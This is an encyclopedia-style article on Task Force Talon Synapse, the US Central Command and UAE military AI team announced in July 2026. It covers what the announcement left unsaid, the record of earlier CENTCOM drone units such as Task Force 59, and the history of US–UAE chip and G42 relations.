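# The US Central Command and UAE military AI task force (Task Force Talon Synapse)

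## What was announced on 28 July 2026

Task Force Talon Synapse is a joint military team of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), based in Abu Dhabi and meant to get artificial intelligence into military use faster. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is responsible for American military operations in the Middle East and parts of Central and South Asia, announced the plan for the team on 28 July 2026. The team appears to have launched in late August, according to *Emerging Technologies and U.S. Military Power in the Gulf*, an analysis published that September by AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf states.

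Central Command has its headquarters at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida. It directs US forces in its region. The Army, the Navy and the other services recruit and equip those forces.

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates with about 10 million people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026), it hosts US personnel at its military facilities, buys American missile defences and combat aircraft, and is a Major Defense Partner, a US designation for closer military cooperation without a treaty duty to defend the other country. Nearly 5,000 US service members were in the UAE at the time of the announcement, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates*. Emirati forces were then supporting the United States and Israel in their war with Iran.

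### The release, point by point

Most public information about the unit comes from one short press release. In it, CENTCOM (2026) reported an agreement with the UAE to establish a "bilateral task force" that would speed up development of military AI applications.

The release does not explain the name. A synapse is the junction between two nerve cells, which suits an AI team. Readers who search for the name may also find Task Force Talon, a separate US Army air-defence unit on the Pacific island of Guam, which *Task Force Talon* (Menzies, 2017) describes.

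Central Command gave only the city as the team's location. The exact site matters because a US compound on an Emirati air base, an Emirati ministry and a company's offices would each put the team's computers under different control.

The team was to have about 20 American and Emirati members with expertise in AI, data and cybersecurity. The three skills depend on each other, because an AI model is of little use to a military until someone has put the military's records into a form the model can read, and a model with access to those records is an obvious target. Central Command did not say how many members would come from each country, or whether the "personnel" would include soldiers, civil servants or contractors. The team is tiny compared with the 5,000 people already in the country, though headcount is a poor guide to what a software team can produce.

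Central Command listed three areas of work: intelligence support, protection of critical infrastructure, and monitoring of "the regional security environment". It did not name a product for any of them, so the examples that follow are illustrations, not reports of what the team is building.

For intelligence support, a program could compare today's satellite photograph of an airfield with last week's and mark the aircraft that have moved, so that an analyst checks a dozen spots instead of the whole image. Critical infrastructure means the power stations, desalination plants, ports and data centres that a country cannot do without. To help protect it, a program might learn the normal traffic on a water plant's control network and raise an alarm when a command arrives from an unfamiliar machine. For regional monitoring, software could compare the positions ships broadcast with radar tracks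 and list the ships that have stopped broadcasting or are reporting the wrong position.

Each of these would be a decision-support tool, meaning software that sorts data or suggests options while a person makes the decision. It is not known whether the team will build only such tools. The three areas do not mention weapons or choosing targets, but Central Command did not rule them out. The same software in the first example could mark aircraft for a routine report on Iranian readiness or for a list of targets to bomb. Capt. Tim Hawkins, Central Command's spokesman, told DefenseScoop that new AI tools would help the command remain "a highly effective and lethal fighting force", a broader aim than the three areas suggest.

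Emirati officials listed cybersecurity as a field of work for the unit, according to Express News' *US and UAE announce the establishment of a military AI task force* (2026), an Urdu-language report from Pakistan. The American release mentions cybersecurity only as a skill of the staff.

The release is also unclear about the team's daily work, which it describes as "accelerating the development" of applications in its opening sentence and "integrating" them in its closing one. Development can mean writing new software, while integration means fitting existing software to the data, networks and habits of the people who will use it. The difference affects each country's questions about ownership and security, because a team that mostly integrates depends on whoever made the original product. Integration seems more likely, but that is an inference from the team's small size.

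Central Command planned the formal launch for "the coming weeks". The word "agreement" was slightly premature, because the two sides had not yet signed the memorandum of understanding that would set up the unit.

### Cooper, Tahnoon and the earlier talks

The release names two people, Adm. Brad Cooper and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. As commander of Central Command, Cooper is in charge of US operations across the region. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's National Security Adviser and Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

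Tahnoon is a brother of the Emirati ruler and is nicknamed the "spy sheikh" for his central role in the country's intelligence work, according to Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM announces US-UAE task force on AI*. The article also cites Wall Street Journal reporting that he has put billions of his own fortune into AI. He chairs G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company at the centre of US–UAE technology agreements, according to tbreak's *US-UAE military AI task force signals a strategic tech shift* (2026). Tahnoon, who discussed the task force with Cooper, therefore heads a company that could plausibly supply it. Central Command's release named no companies, and whether G42 has any part in the task force is unknown.

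News outlets disagree about whose idea the task force was. The National credits Tahnoon with raising it, and tbreak credits Cooper. CENTCOM says only that the two men "discussed the idea of potentially forming the task force" in 2025, which supports neither account.

The release also mentions a trip to the region in June 2026, during which Central Command met AI industry leaders and Emirati defence officials. The National reports that they met to discuss details of the task force, which again goes further than the release. The release only places the trip after the sentence about Cooper and Tahnoon. The two are probably connected, but Central Command did not name the companies or say what the meetings covered.

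### What a task force is, and what a memorandum does

A military task force is a group of people or units that a commander brings together for a particular job, often for a limited time. Its size and work can be almost anything. Two weeks after the Talon Synapse announcement, Central Command announced Task Force Falcon Strike, a multinational unit that will operate one-way attack drones, as reported in Seapower Magazine's *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026). Falcon Strike has little in common with a 20-person software team, though both are called task forces.

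The staff of a task force can come from several organisations, which keep their own identities. The U.S. Army's *Cyber Joint Inter-Agency Task Forces*, a proposal and not official doctrine, describes a core of personnel from two bodies, to which other bodies add people on a permanent, semi-permanent or as-needed basis, with memoranda governing the arrangement. Combining staff is harder in a task force between two countries, since each side answers to a different government and works under different secrecy laws.

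The announcement of Talon Synapse was not a treaty and did not oblige either country to defend the other. A treaty is legally binding on states, and the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent before the president can ratify one.

The task force also differs from a procurement programme, in which a government decides what equipment it needs, sets money aside and contracts with a supplier for delivery. The UAE has long bought US equipment this way, and the Congressional Research Service puts US arms sales to the country at more than $33.8 billion between 1950 and 2023. In its July release, Central Command described a team and offered the UAE nothing for sale. A team can start work sooner than a weapons programme can deliver, and it is easier to close down.

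Such a team works under a memorandum of understanding, a written arrangement in which two governments or ministries set out how they will work together. For a joint unit, it would normally cover who sends people, who pays them, who owns the software they write, how each side protects the other's information, and how either side can leave. Some memoranda are legally binding and others are statements of intent. Both kinds have the same title, so readers need the text to tell which kind this is, and Central Command included none of it in the release.

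### How far the claim to be first holds up

Two publications read the phrase "first bilateral task force" differently. Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, called it the "world's first" task force of its kind. TBBW's *CENTCOM goes all-in on AI with first bilateral UAE task force* (2026), an article in a Tampa Bay business magazine, describes it as Central Command's first with the UAE. The release's headline, which refers to a "1st Bilateral AI Task Force with UAE", fits this narrower reading. The release's first sentence does not include that limit, so Gulf News had some basis for its reading. But the newspaper added the word "world's", and Central Command offered no comparison with other countries to support it.

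The claim would be false if it were about agreements, because the UAE and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding on AI in September 2021, covering the transfer of knowledge, investment and standards. A day later, the UAE's Tawazun Economic Council and the British defence ministry signed a second memorandum, on defence research and development. Helou (2021) reported both in *UAE, Britain ink defense research and AI tech deals*.

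Those deals are a fair test because they also involved the UAE and a close Western military partner, and covered AI and defence in the same week. But they were much less substantial. The AI memorandum was not specifically military. The head of Tawazun described the defence memorandum as a framework for strengthening industrial ties and finding commercial opportunities. An industry source told Helou that the parties were still exploring and expected to focus eventually on matters such as aligning research programmes, supply chains and maintenance. The article mentions no joint team working on military software.

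AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has also included military AI since 2021, but it has three members. The United States and the UAE already had a two-country AI body before July 2026, a joint working group that was a forum for officials rather than a military unit. The group first met on 26 March, according to Geo News' *US, UAE deepen AI partnership despite regional tensions*.

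The two militaries already worked together before Talon Synapse. They have had a defence cooperation agreement since 1994, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *US, UAE Expand Defense Partnership With New AI Task Force*. The UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Joint Military Training* says that US Marines train the UAE's Presidential Guard in skills that include protecting critical infrastructure, and that a partnership with the Texas National Guard, begun in 2025, extends to cybersecurity. Their cooperation therefore already covered these two subjects on Talon Synapse's list in some form.

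The task force is new in that it is meant to put Americans and Emiratis in one team, in one city, under a military label, working only on AI applications. Neither the 2021 memoranda nor the March working group combined these features, and coverage of the July announcement mentions no earlier two-country unit that did. This is weak support for calling it the "world's first", because governments do not disclose every military software team they run. The evidence supports little more than "first publicly announced".

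Central Command also uses the word "first" freely, and almost any new unit can be called the first of its kind if it is described narrowly enough. The text that Seapower Magazine carried described Central Command's drone unit in August as the "first-ever multi-domain, multinational attack drone task force".

### What Central Command left out

The press release is vague enough to describe either a liaison office that tests commercial software on unclassified data or a development team with access to both countries' intelligence. The memorandum may well settle matters that the release does not cover.

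The most obvious omission is funding. CENTCOM gave no budget and did not say how the two countries would divide the costs. The salaries of 20 people are trivial by defence standards, but the cost of the computing power to run advanced models on large volumes of imagery or intercepted communications may not be.

Central Command also did not name a commander for the unit. Cooper heads Central Command, but that does not mean he runs the unit day to day. The release does not specify whether an American, an Emirati or both will lead it, or what happens if the two governments disagree about what to build.

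Central Command also did not name the suppliers or, as tbreak observed, specify the systems, models or data that the team would use. The risks of leaks and of dependence on a vendor would differ greatly between a commercial model running in an Emirati data centre, an American model on a US military network and software written by the team itself.

The release does not give a classification level. That level, which limits who may see the information, would affect what the team can build more than any other factor. For example, a tool for spotting missile launchers has to be trained on examples of them, and the best examples are likely to be secret. Americans can share protected military information with Emirati colleagues only after it has gone through foreign disclosure, the formal US process for deciding what another country may receive. In comments to Breaking Defense on the day of the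 announcement, a former senior defence official raised questions about such sharing.

The release also contains nothing on whether the tools may help select targets, what checks a person must make before acting on their output, or which country's law applies if the two differ. It is unclear whether both militaries will get the same tools. Cooper promised AI advances for "our warfighters", which could mean American troops or those of both countries.

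Central Command set no measure of success. Cooper spoke of "innovation at speed and scale", but the release gives no number of applications, no delivery date and no commitment to report results. Without these, an outsider could confirm that the unit had opened but not whether it was working.

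## Central Command's earlier technology units, 2021 to 2025

Central Command and the service headquarters under it set up several small technology units before Talon Synapse. Their record is the best public evidence of what a team of about 20 can deliver. This evidence should be read with some care, because most of the units worked on drones and most of the published figures come from the officers who ran them.

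Cooper, then a vice admiral commanding US naval forces in the Middle East, set up the oldest unit, Task Force 59, in Bahrain on 9 September 2021. His headquarters, U.S. Naval Forces Central Command (NAVCENT), directs the Navy's 5th Fleet and answers to Central Command. According to Binnie's *5th Fleet sets up task force to integrate AI and unmanned assets*, Cooper wanted the unit to improve "maritime domain awareness", or knowing which vessels are at sea and what they are doing. He also wanted it to deter smugglers and hostile navies, on the theory that they hold back when they expect to be caught on camera.

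### How Task Force 59 worked

The unit started with equipment that companies already made. Its boats were commercial and unclassified, and carried cameras and other sensors, as Cooper explained in Defense One's *As a Groundbreaking Unmanned Task Force Hits Stride* (2023). Some were slow and could watch one area for months, while others were built for speed. A three-week trial in Bahrain in late 2022 included 15 systems from 17 companies, and 10 of the systems were new to the Middle East, according to NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Completes Digital Horizon Event* (2022). The trial let the Navy see how products performed in local conditions before it committed to buying any.

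The unit then connected the boats. They sent images and data to the cloud through a mesh network, in which each device can relay for the others, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy’s Task Force 59 reaches full operational capability* (2023). Without a shared network, sailors would have had a separate screen for each company's drone. At the Bahrain trial, the unit used AI to show the relevant data from several drones on one screen, and a single operator could control five of them, according to The Maritime Executive.

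AI software also searched the images for vessels and classified what it found, so sailors did not have to watch hours of empty sea. The person on watch could then concentrate on anything that looked out of place and decide whether to send a crewed ship.

The unit then held trials with partner navies. NAVCENT's *U.S., UAE Naval Forces Complete First-Ever Bilateral Unmanned Exercise* (2023) describes a week-long exercise that the unit held with the Emirati navy in February 2023, its first with the UAE. Five unmanned boats filmed passing vessels off the Emirati coast and sent the pictures to operations centres ashore, where AI programs helped to detect and classify the ships. Task Force 59 supplied at least four of the five boats. Its lead planner, Lt. Jay Faylo, said the exercise gave the Navy new data on which to train its AI.

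This exercise is the closest precedent for Talon Synapse because Americans and Emiratis fed data from shared operations into AI software. But it lasted only a week, and the data were pictures of passing ships, which are among the least sensitive material two militaries could share.

The last step was to put a system into regular use or reject it. NAVCENT reported in 2022 that some of the drones were already contributing to daily surveillance. It is less clear which ones the unit rejected, because navies seldom publicize those decisions.

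Task Force 59 held its first exercise at sea, with Bahrain, less than seven weeks after it opened. By January 2023, 15 months in, Cooper had declared it fully operational, citing 11 two-country exercises, three large international ones and more than 30,000 hours of boat operations. That March it had a staff of 30, and its team included representatives of seven countries (Gross, 2023, *Task Force 59 Welcomes New Commander during Ceremony in Jordan*). It was similar in size to Talon Synapse.

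If the Navy counted each boat's hours separately, 30,000 hours over 15 months means an average of only about three boats were at sea at any moment. The numbers of hours and exercises also do not show whether the boats found anything that crewed ships and aircraft would have missed.

Another advantage of buying unclassified equipment was that the Navy would lose few secrets if it was captured. Iranian forces tried and failed twice in the summer of 2022 to take the unit's Saildrones, a type of commercial wind-powered surveillance boat.

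### The fleet of 100 boats

Cooper's larger plan was a regional fleet of 100 unmanned boats patrolling Middle Eastern waters by the summer of 2023. He set that goal in March 2022 and expected partner countries to make most of the investment, Seapower (2022) reported. Most of the expected benefit came from pooling the data the boats collected. NAVCENT's *Fifth Fleet Commander Explains the Role of Unmanned, A.I. in Middle East* includes a prediction that a network of partners could increase shared awareness of the sea "by 30 or 40 times".

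The fleet reached about half its target size. The Navy said in February 2023 that it was approaching 50 boats, and it still had about 50 at the end of that summer, roughly 20 of them American. An unnamed military official told Stars and Stripes (2024) that the Navy had since abandoned the target and switched its focus from a number to "an operational capability".

Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute in Washington, blamed the sharing arrangement. Clark, who had spoken to Gulf and 5th Fleet officials, told the newspaper that Gulf countries were interested in buying such boats for themselves but less keen to use them in a joint effort led by Task Force 59. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had the money and had said they were willing to invest. But Gulf states sometimes compete with each other, and they hesitated to share sensitive information. Capt. Colin Corridan, who led the unit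 from March 2023, gave a milder explanation, saying that other navies found it hard to make the "cultural leap" to boats without crews.

Joe Buccino, a former Central Command spokesman who had led much of the early publicity, said that the figure of 100 had always been something of an aspiration and that the Navy had moved the deadline at least three times. By his account, the plan was already late when the war that began with Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 drew attention elsewhere.

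The Navy gave a thin reply. A 5th Fleet spokesman said the fleet was concentrating on "delivering new capabilities" and would not name any country that had joined, citing the sensitivities of those involved. Michael Bohnert of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, offered a better defence, arguing that everyone was still learning about unmanned boats from the war in Ukraine, so the United States had time for a few years of development.

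The fleet was held back by a shortfall in partners' contributions rather than by the technology. The Americans had put in their 20 boats by January 2023. Bohnert's point about the technology is fair, but Clark's explanation fits the shortfall better. It is also more worrying for Talon Synapse, because the UAE was among the countries Clark had in mind.

### The Corsair in the war with Iran

Task Force 59's best-known results came three years later with the Corsair, a 24-foot unmanned boat made by Saronic, a Texas company. It can carry 1,000 pounds for 1,000 nautical miles and travel at more than 35 knots. Saronic unveiled it in October 2024 and had built 30 by May 2026, according to AGSI. The Navy signed a production agreement worth more than $392 million in 2025, and Task Force 59 began to field the boats in the region in late March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime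 drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026).

On 8 June 2026 a US Army Apache helicopter went down off the coast of Oman. One of the unit's Corsairs picked up the two crew members and carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard. The rescue took about two hours. It was the first time the US military had publicly reported using an unmanned boat to recover aircrew in a war. Hawkins, the Central Command spokesman, said the military chose the Corsair because it was nearby and capable, MarineLink reported. It is unclear from his account how much of the trip the boat steered itself, so the rescue is better evidence that unmanned boats on patrol are useful than that the AI aboard them is.

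On 12 July three Corsairs carrying explosives hit Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) describes the attack as the first American use of sea drones in combat. Video from one boat shows a small submarine on a maintenance gantry, and independent analysts matched the images to a point deep inside the base, according to The Aviationist (2026). The boats clearly got inside the base, but the extent of the damage is unknown because the video stops at the explosions.

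Accounts differ on who ran the attack. A defence official told USNI News, a naval news service, that Central Command had carried it out directly, without Task Force 59 or the Navy. *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight* (Altman, 2026) credited Task Force 59 in December with the attack and with both Corsair rescues up to then. The official's account is probably right, since it dates from the days after the strike and addresses the question directly, while Altman mentions the unit in passing. If so, the attack was a success for the boat, but only indirectly for Task Force 59, which had fielded it.

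The second rescue came on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 fighter went down over the Strait of Hormuz and a drone boat helped recover the pilot. A US official identified the boat as a Corsair, according to The Korea Times' *F-16 fighter jet goes down over the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). By then the Navy had also taken Corsairs to an exercise in Panama, according to Seapower's *Corsair Autonomous Surface Craft Help Patrol Panamanian Waters* (2026).

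Saronic designed the Corsair and the Navy paid for it. Task Force 59 contributed staff who were already in the region, knew how to run unmanned boats, and could put a new model to work. The unit carried out the first rescue about ten weeks after the Corsair was first fielded, but the unit itself had taken four and a half years to build.

### Task Force 99 and the two units of 2025

The Air Force copied the idea on a smaller scale. Task Force 99 formally began in October 2022 at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, where its members at first worked in converted dormitory rooms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Task Force 99 Looks to ‘Impose a Cost’*. They were volunteers who wanted the US military to use small commercial drones after years of defending bases against them, Air Force Times (2023) reported. The team had about 15 members, according to an article from George Washington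 University.

By late February 2023 the team had completed its first evaluation in the region, of a small commercial mapping drone. That October the team was flying the Kestrel, a 3D-printed drone, in real operations, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). According to Defense One's *Air Force’s Mideast drone experiments may feed Replicator effort* (2023), a Kestrel cost about $2,500, and the team was passing its ideas back to the Pentagon. Replicator was a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones within two years.

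In March 2024 Task Force 99 worked with an Air Force innovation programme and Titan Dynamics, a California company, to test a drone. Software had designed the drone in minutes, and a team could print and fly it within a day. A few months later the unit was considering a branch in the United States, according to Defense One's *Air Force tests AI-designed, 3D-printed drones* (2024). The unit has made cheap products quickly, and its record shows that 15 people can get a simple product into use within a year. None of its products has a wartime record comparable to the Corsair's.

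Cooper took over Central Command in 2025 and brought the approach with him. On 23 September that year he launched the Rapid Employment Joint Task Force, which coordinates the technology work of the different services. Joy Shanaberger, the command's chief technology officer, leads it and set a goal of getting equipment to troops "in 60 days or less" (CENTCOM, 2025). The task force works on capability, software and "tech diplomacy", which presumably means technology projects with partner countries. Talon Synapse, as a joint software team in Abu Dhabi, would fit under both software and tech diplomacy, but it is not known whether it answers to Shanaberger.

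Task Force Scorpion Strike followed on 3 December 2025. Its job was to build the US military's first squadron of one-way attack drones in the Middle East. These drones fly into a target and explode. The squadron's drone, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), is based on Iran's Shahed. Staff from Special Operations Command Central, which runs US special forces in the region, led the work. They had already formed the squadron when Central Command announced the task force, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025).

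Less than three months later, on 28 February 2026, the unit's drones flew in the opening attacks on Iran. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Central Command did not say what they hit, so the public record shows that the drones were ready in time but gives little evidence of how well they worked.

| Unit and start date | Task | Known size | Partners | First reported use | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
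| Task Force 59, September 2021 | Unmanned boats and AI for watching the sea | 30 staff in March 2023 | Regional navies, drone companies | Exercise with Bahrain within seven weeks | Half of a planned 100-boat fleet; helicopter crew rescued in June 2026 |
| Task Force 99, October 2022 | Cheap aerial drones | About 15 | Drone companies, Air Force innovation staff | Trial of a mapping drone within five months | Kestrel in operations within about a year |
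| Rapid Employment Joint Task Force, September 2025 | Coordinating new technology across the services | Unknown | US service task forces, regional partners | Unknown | Unknown |
| Task Force Scorpion Strike, December 2025 | One-way attack drones | Unknown | Special Operations Command Central | Combat within three months | Targets and damage unknown |

### From trial to programme

A small unit can run a trial, but it rarely has the money to buy a system in quantity and maintain it for years. That requires one of the military services to create an acquisition programme with its own budget. The Navy has had "limited success" in doing this with robotic systems over several decades, according to *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO interviewed more than 200 defence officials for the report.

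GAO found two main causes. Senior leaders changed often, and priorities changed with them, so reforms that the Navy had recognised as necessary for over a decade stayed unfinished. The Navy also divided its budget by type of vessel, so drones had to compete with submarines and aircraft carriers for money and usually lost. The Navy fixed the requirements for its largest drone projects at the start, and parts of those projects were out of date by the time they could deliver.

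In a 2022 audit, GAO urged the Navy to write criteria for deciding when a prototype was ready to become a programme, and to measure how its unmanned systems performed as a whole. As of September 2024 the Navy had no such performance measures, although it was buying and testing more systems than before.

The Navy accepted GAO's later findings and in 2025 put one senior official in charge of buying robotic systems. The findings date from March 2025, when GAO finished a classified version, so they do not cover one counterexample, the Corsair, which went from unveiling to a large production contract in about a year. GAO did not single out Task Force 59, and it criticized the Navy's purchasing system more than small units.

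Adm. Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said in December 2026 that the Navy knew how to use unmanned boats but found it hard to deliver them across an ocean and sustain them for months. Rough seas and basing were both problems for small boats. Caudle had told sailors in September that the Navy's facilities in Bahrain, where Task Force 59 began, were unusable because of Iranian attacks.

### What carries over to a shared software team

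Most of Caudle's difficulties would not affect Talon Synapse, because software does not need a harbour and a second copy costs almost nothing. The equivalent obstacle is that the people responsible for a military network must approve any program before it is used there, and a joint team may need this approval in each country.

The task force could probably match the earlier units' speed if it starts with products that are nearly finished. All the earlier units' quick results came from such products, including commercial boats, shop-bought drones and an existing LUCAS squadron. A team of 20 adapting an existing AI product could plausibly have something in trial within a few months. There is no similar precedent for a team this small writing a major military system from scratch.

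Sharing data is also still a problem for Talon Synapse. It has only one partner, so Emirati officials need not worry about what Saudi Arabia or Qatar will see, which removes part of the difficulty Clark described. But Task Force 59 made sharing simpler by collecting unclassified pictures of ships, while Talon Synapse's intelligence work would probably need classified data, which is harder to share.

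GAO's question of who takes over after the trial matters at least as much for software as for hardware. A drone will probably still work six months later, but an AI model trained to recognise Iranian boats becomes less accurate as Iran changes or disguises them, so someone has to keep retraining it with new data.

Outsiders will also find a software team much harder to judge. Journalists could count Task Force 59's boats and notice that there were 50 instead of 100. If a program misses a boat that is laying mines, probably nobody outside the operations room will know that the program could have flagged it.

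## US–UAE technology and defence ties up to the end of 2025

US officials were slow to license exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE because they feared the chips would end up serving China. They began to relent in 2024, under President Joe Biden, and President Donald Trump's administration moved much faster in 2025. By the end of that year, Washington had approved large chip exports to the UAE, and Cooper had discussed a joint military AI team with Tahnoon.

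### Huawei, Khalifa port and G42

The UAE depends on the United States for much of its defence and on China for much of its trade. Emirati officials valued non-oil trade with China, the UAE's largest trading partner, at $82 billion in 2023, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The US and Emirati governments disagreed for years about which parts of the UAE's business with China were a security risk.

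One dispute concerned Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied equipment for the UAE's 5G mobile network. A company that builds and maintains a network is well placed to collect data from it, and US forces operate within range of the Emirati network. The issue complicated the UAE's attempt to buy the F-35, an advanced US fighter jet, and Emirati officials suspended talks in December 2021. The sale had made no progress by the time Trump visited in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *US and UAE ink agreement formalizing major defense partnership* (2025).

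The two countries also disagreed over Khalifa port, near Abu Dhabi. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that US intelligence agencies suspected China of secretly building a military facility there, and that work had stopped after American officials objected. Anwar Gargash, a senior Emirati diplomatic adviser, confirmed the next month that the UAE had halted construction but denied that the facility was military. Public evidence does not establish the facility's purpose.

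G42, founded in 2018, drew the same suspicion in AI. US national security officials criticised links between companies in its portfolio and Chinese military and intelligence firms. They also criticised the past business affiliations of its chief executive, Peng Xiao, who had given up American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. After a public scandal in 2019, G42 reportedly also absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm involved in hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists.

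Chips are harder to control than most military exports because people can use them remotely. A customer in China could rent computing time on a chip in Abu Dhabi, and inspectors would not detect this by counting the hardware.

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to a group of countries including the UAE. Reports that Washington refused an Emirati request for chips that year are hard to confirm, because the department normally keeps decisions on individual licences confidential. Licensing delays are better documented, and Emirati and Microsoft officials told CSIS that Huawei and the Chinese government were using them to argue that the United States was an unreliable partner.

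### How far G42 broke with China

G42 responded by publicly siding with the United States. A senior representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had sold its stakes in three Chinese companies in November 2023: TikTok's owner ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times that December. By February 2024, G42's $10 billion investment arm said it had sold all its Chinese investments.

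G42 also removed Chinese equipment from its data centres. Its representatives valued the scrapped hardware at $1.7–2 billion, though one admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value.

Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. The companies planned three new data centres in the UAE to run Microsoft's cloud service, with room for nearly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. The deal reportedly barred G42 from using Microsoft's services or the chips for surveillance, and required it to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. The permission requirement could apply if G42 supplied Task Force Talon Synapse with products built on that technology, but its exact wording is not public.

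The CSIS researchers visited the UAE in October 2024, met senior officials and executives, and toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 had built for Microsoft. They concluded that G42 had genuinely separated from Chinese AI technology, but that the UAE as a whole had made a much narrower break. They advised Washington to support Microsoft's projects and to be cautious about the UAE's larger AI plans.

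The removal of the Huawei hardware is the best-supported part of G42's account. Microsoft officials said their staff had seen workers stripping it out. Microsoft had an interest in the matter because it wanted export licences for its Emirati data centres, but giving a false account would have been a serious risk while Congress and the Commerce Department were scrutinising the company.

The sale of the investments is much less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company. Tahnoon oversees both companies, so the shares stayed under his control. For that reason, CSIS called the transfer closer to a reorganisation than a true divestment.

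Other Emirati companies had not made the same choice. The state-owned telecoms group e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 on energy-efficient networks, and the work extended to data centres. e& also owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. A promise by G42 alone would not bind e&, although e&'s work with Huawei does not show that Huawei had access to Microsoft's machines.

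The researchers also found China's silence odd, since Beijing had retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment. They thought it could point to a quiet understanding with the UAE. The silence is weak evidence of such an understanding, because China may have wanted to avoid pushing a large trading partner closer to Washington.

The UAE government paid travel and accommodation costs for some of the study's delegation, and its embassy helped to arrange meetings. The study's conclusions are critical enough that this support does not seem to have biased them much in the UAE's favour. A bigger problem is that a tour and private interviews could not establish who was using the computers remotely. The researchers found the security measures consistent with normal commercial practice but could not fully verify them, and they doubted that commercial security would stop a determined state.

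Emirati officials said the break with China was deliberately limited. One said separation was necessary for sensitive technology, in an "isolated part of our economy". Another called complete separation "anathema". Several said they had chosen the United States because they believed it led in AI, a reason that would weaken if China caught up.

### The defence designation of September 2024

By late 2024 the Biden administration had reportedly approved exports of Nvidia chips to a Microsoft-operated data centre in the UAE. The concession was limited because an American company would run the machines under American licence conditions, but it means the change of policy began before Trump returned to office.

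President Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner on 23 September 2024, when Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan made the first visit to Washington by an Emirati president. India was the only other country with the status. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024) says the status would allow "unprecedented cooperation" through joint training, exercises and work between the two militaries. It does not list any equipment or information that the UAE would receive as a result.

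The designation came two months after the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang, in western China. CSIS warned that the exercise might have given the Chinese military information about Western combat aircraft. The Biden administration evidently decided that closer ties would address this risk better than keeping the UAE at a distance.

President Trump recognised the UAE as a "Major Security Partner" in 2021, and the two countries updated their 1994 defence cooperation agreement in May 2019, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation*. The updated agreement covers joint training, storage of American equipment in the UAE and transfers of advanced weapons. The White House refers to a "2017 Defense Cooperation Agreement", which is probably the same update, dated by when it was signed.

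On the day of the designation, Tahnoon and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, endorsed a separate set of AI principles. The White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers subjects such as safe AI, research, clean energy and efficient licensing, but does not mention military AI. Its closest link to Talon Synapse's later work is a commitment to cooperate on cybersecurity and the resilience of critical infrastructure. The principles were a starting point, and the two presidents told officials to draft a memorandum of understanding on AI. Cooperation on defence was still mostly separate from cooperation on AI.

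### Tahnoon in Washington, March 2025

US–UAE technology and defence ties began to overlap early in 2025. On 3–4 February Gen. Michael Erik Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor at Central Command, visited the UAE and met Tahnoon and the Emirati chief of staff, Lt. Gen. Issa Al Mazrouei. They discussed a "shared interest in defense innovation to include artificial intelligence and technology", according to CENTCOM (2025). The two sides were therefore discussing military AI before Cooper took command, though nothing in that account suggests that Kurilla proposed a joint unit.

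Tahnoon went to Washington the following month. He met the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 18 March, according to Gulf Today's *Tahnoon meets Donald Trump, discusses partnership prospects* (2025). He also had dinner with Trump at the White House and met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks.

The deals announced around Tahnoon bin Zayed's visit to Washington were commercial. Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI joined an investment group for AI infrastructure, and the Abu Dhabi government signed an agreement with Microsoft and a G42 subsidiary for a cloud system to run public services, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed concludes official visit to Washington*. An Emirati state investment company also formed a venture with an American firm to invest $25 billion in energy projects.

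AGSI puts more weight on the trip's military purpose, writing that AI-driven defence cooperation "featured prominently". It points to Tahnoon's meetings with Michael Waltz, then the US national security adviser, and John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA. Those meetings make talks on military AI plausible, but Tahnoon would normally meet both men as the UAE's national security adviser, and the Emirati account mentions AI mainly as a field for investment. The evidence suggests that the visit dealt partly with security, but does not show what, if anything, the men agreed about military AI.

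### The AI Acceleration Partnership

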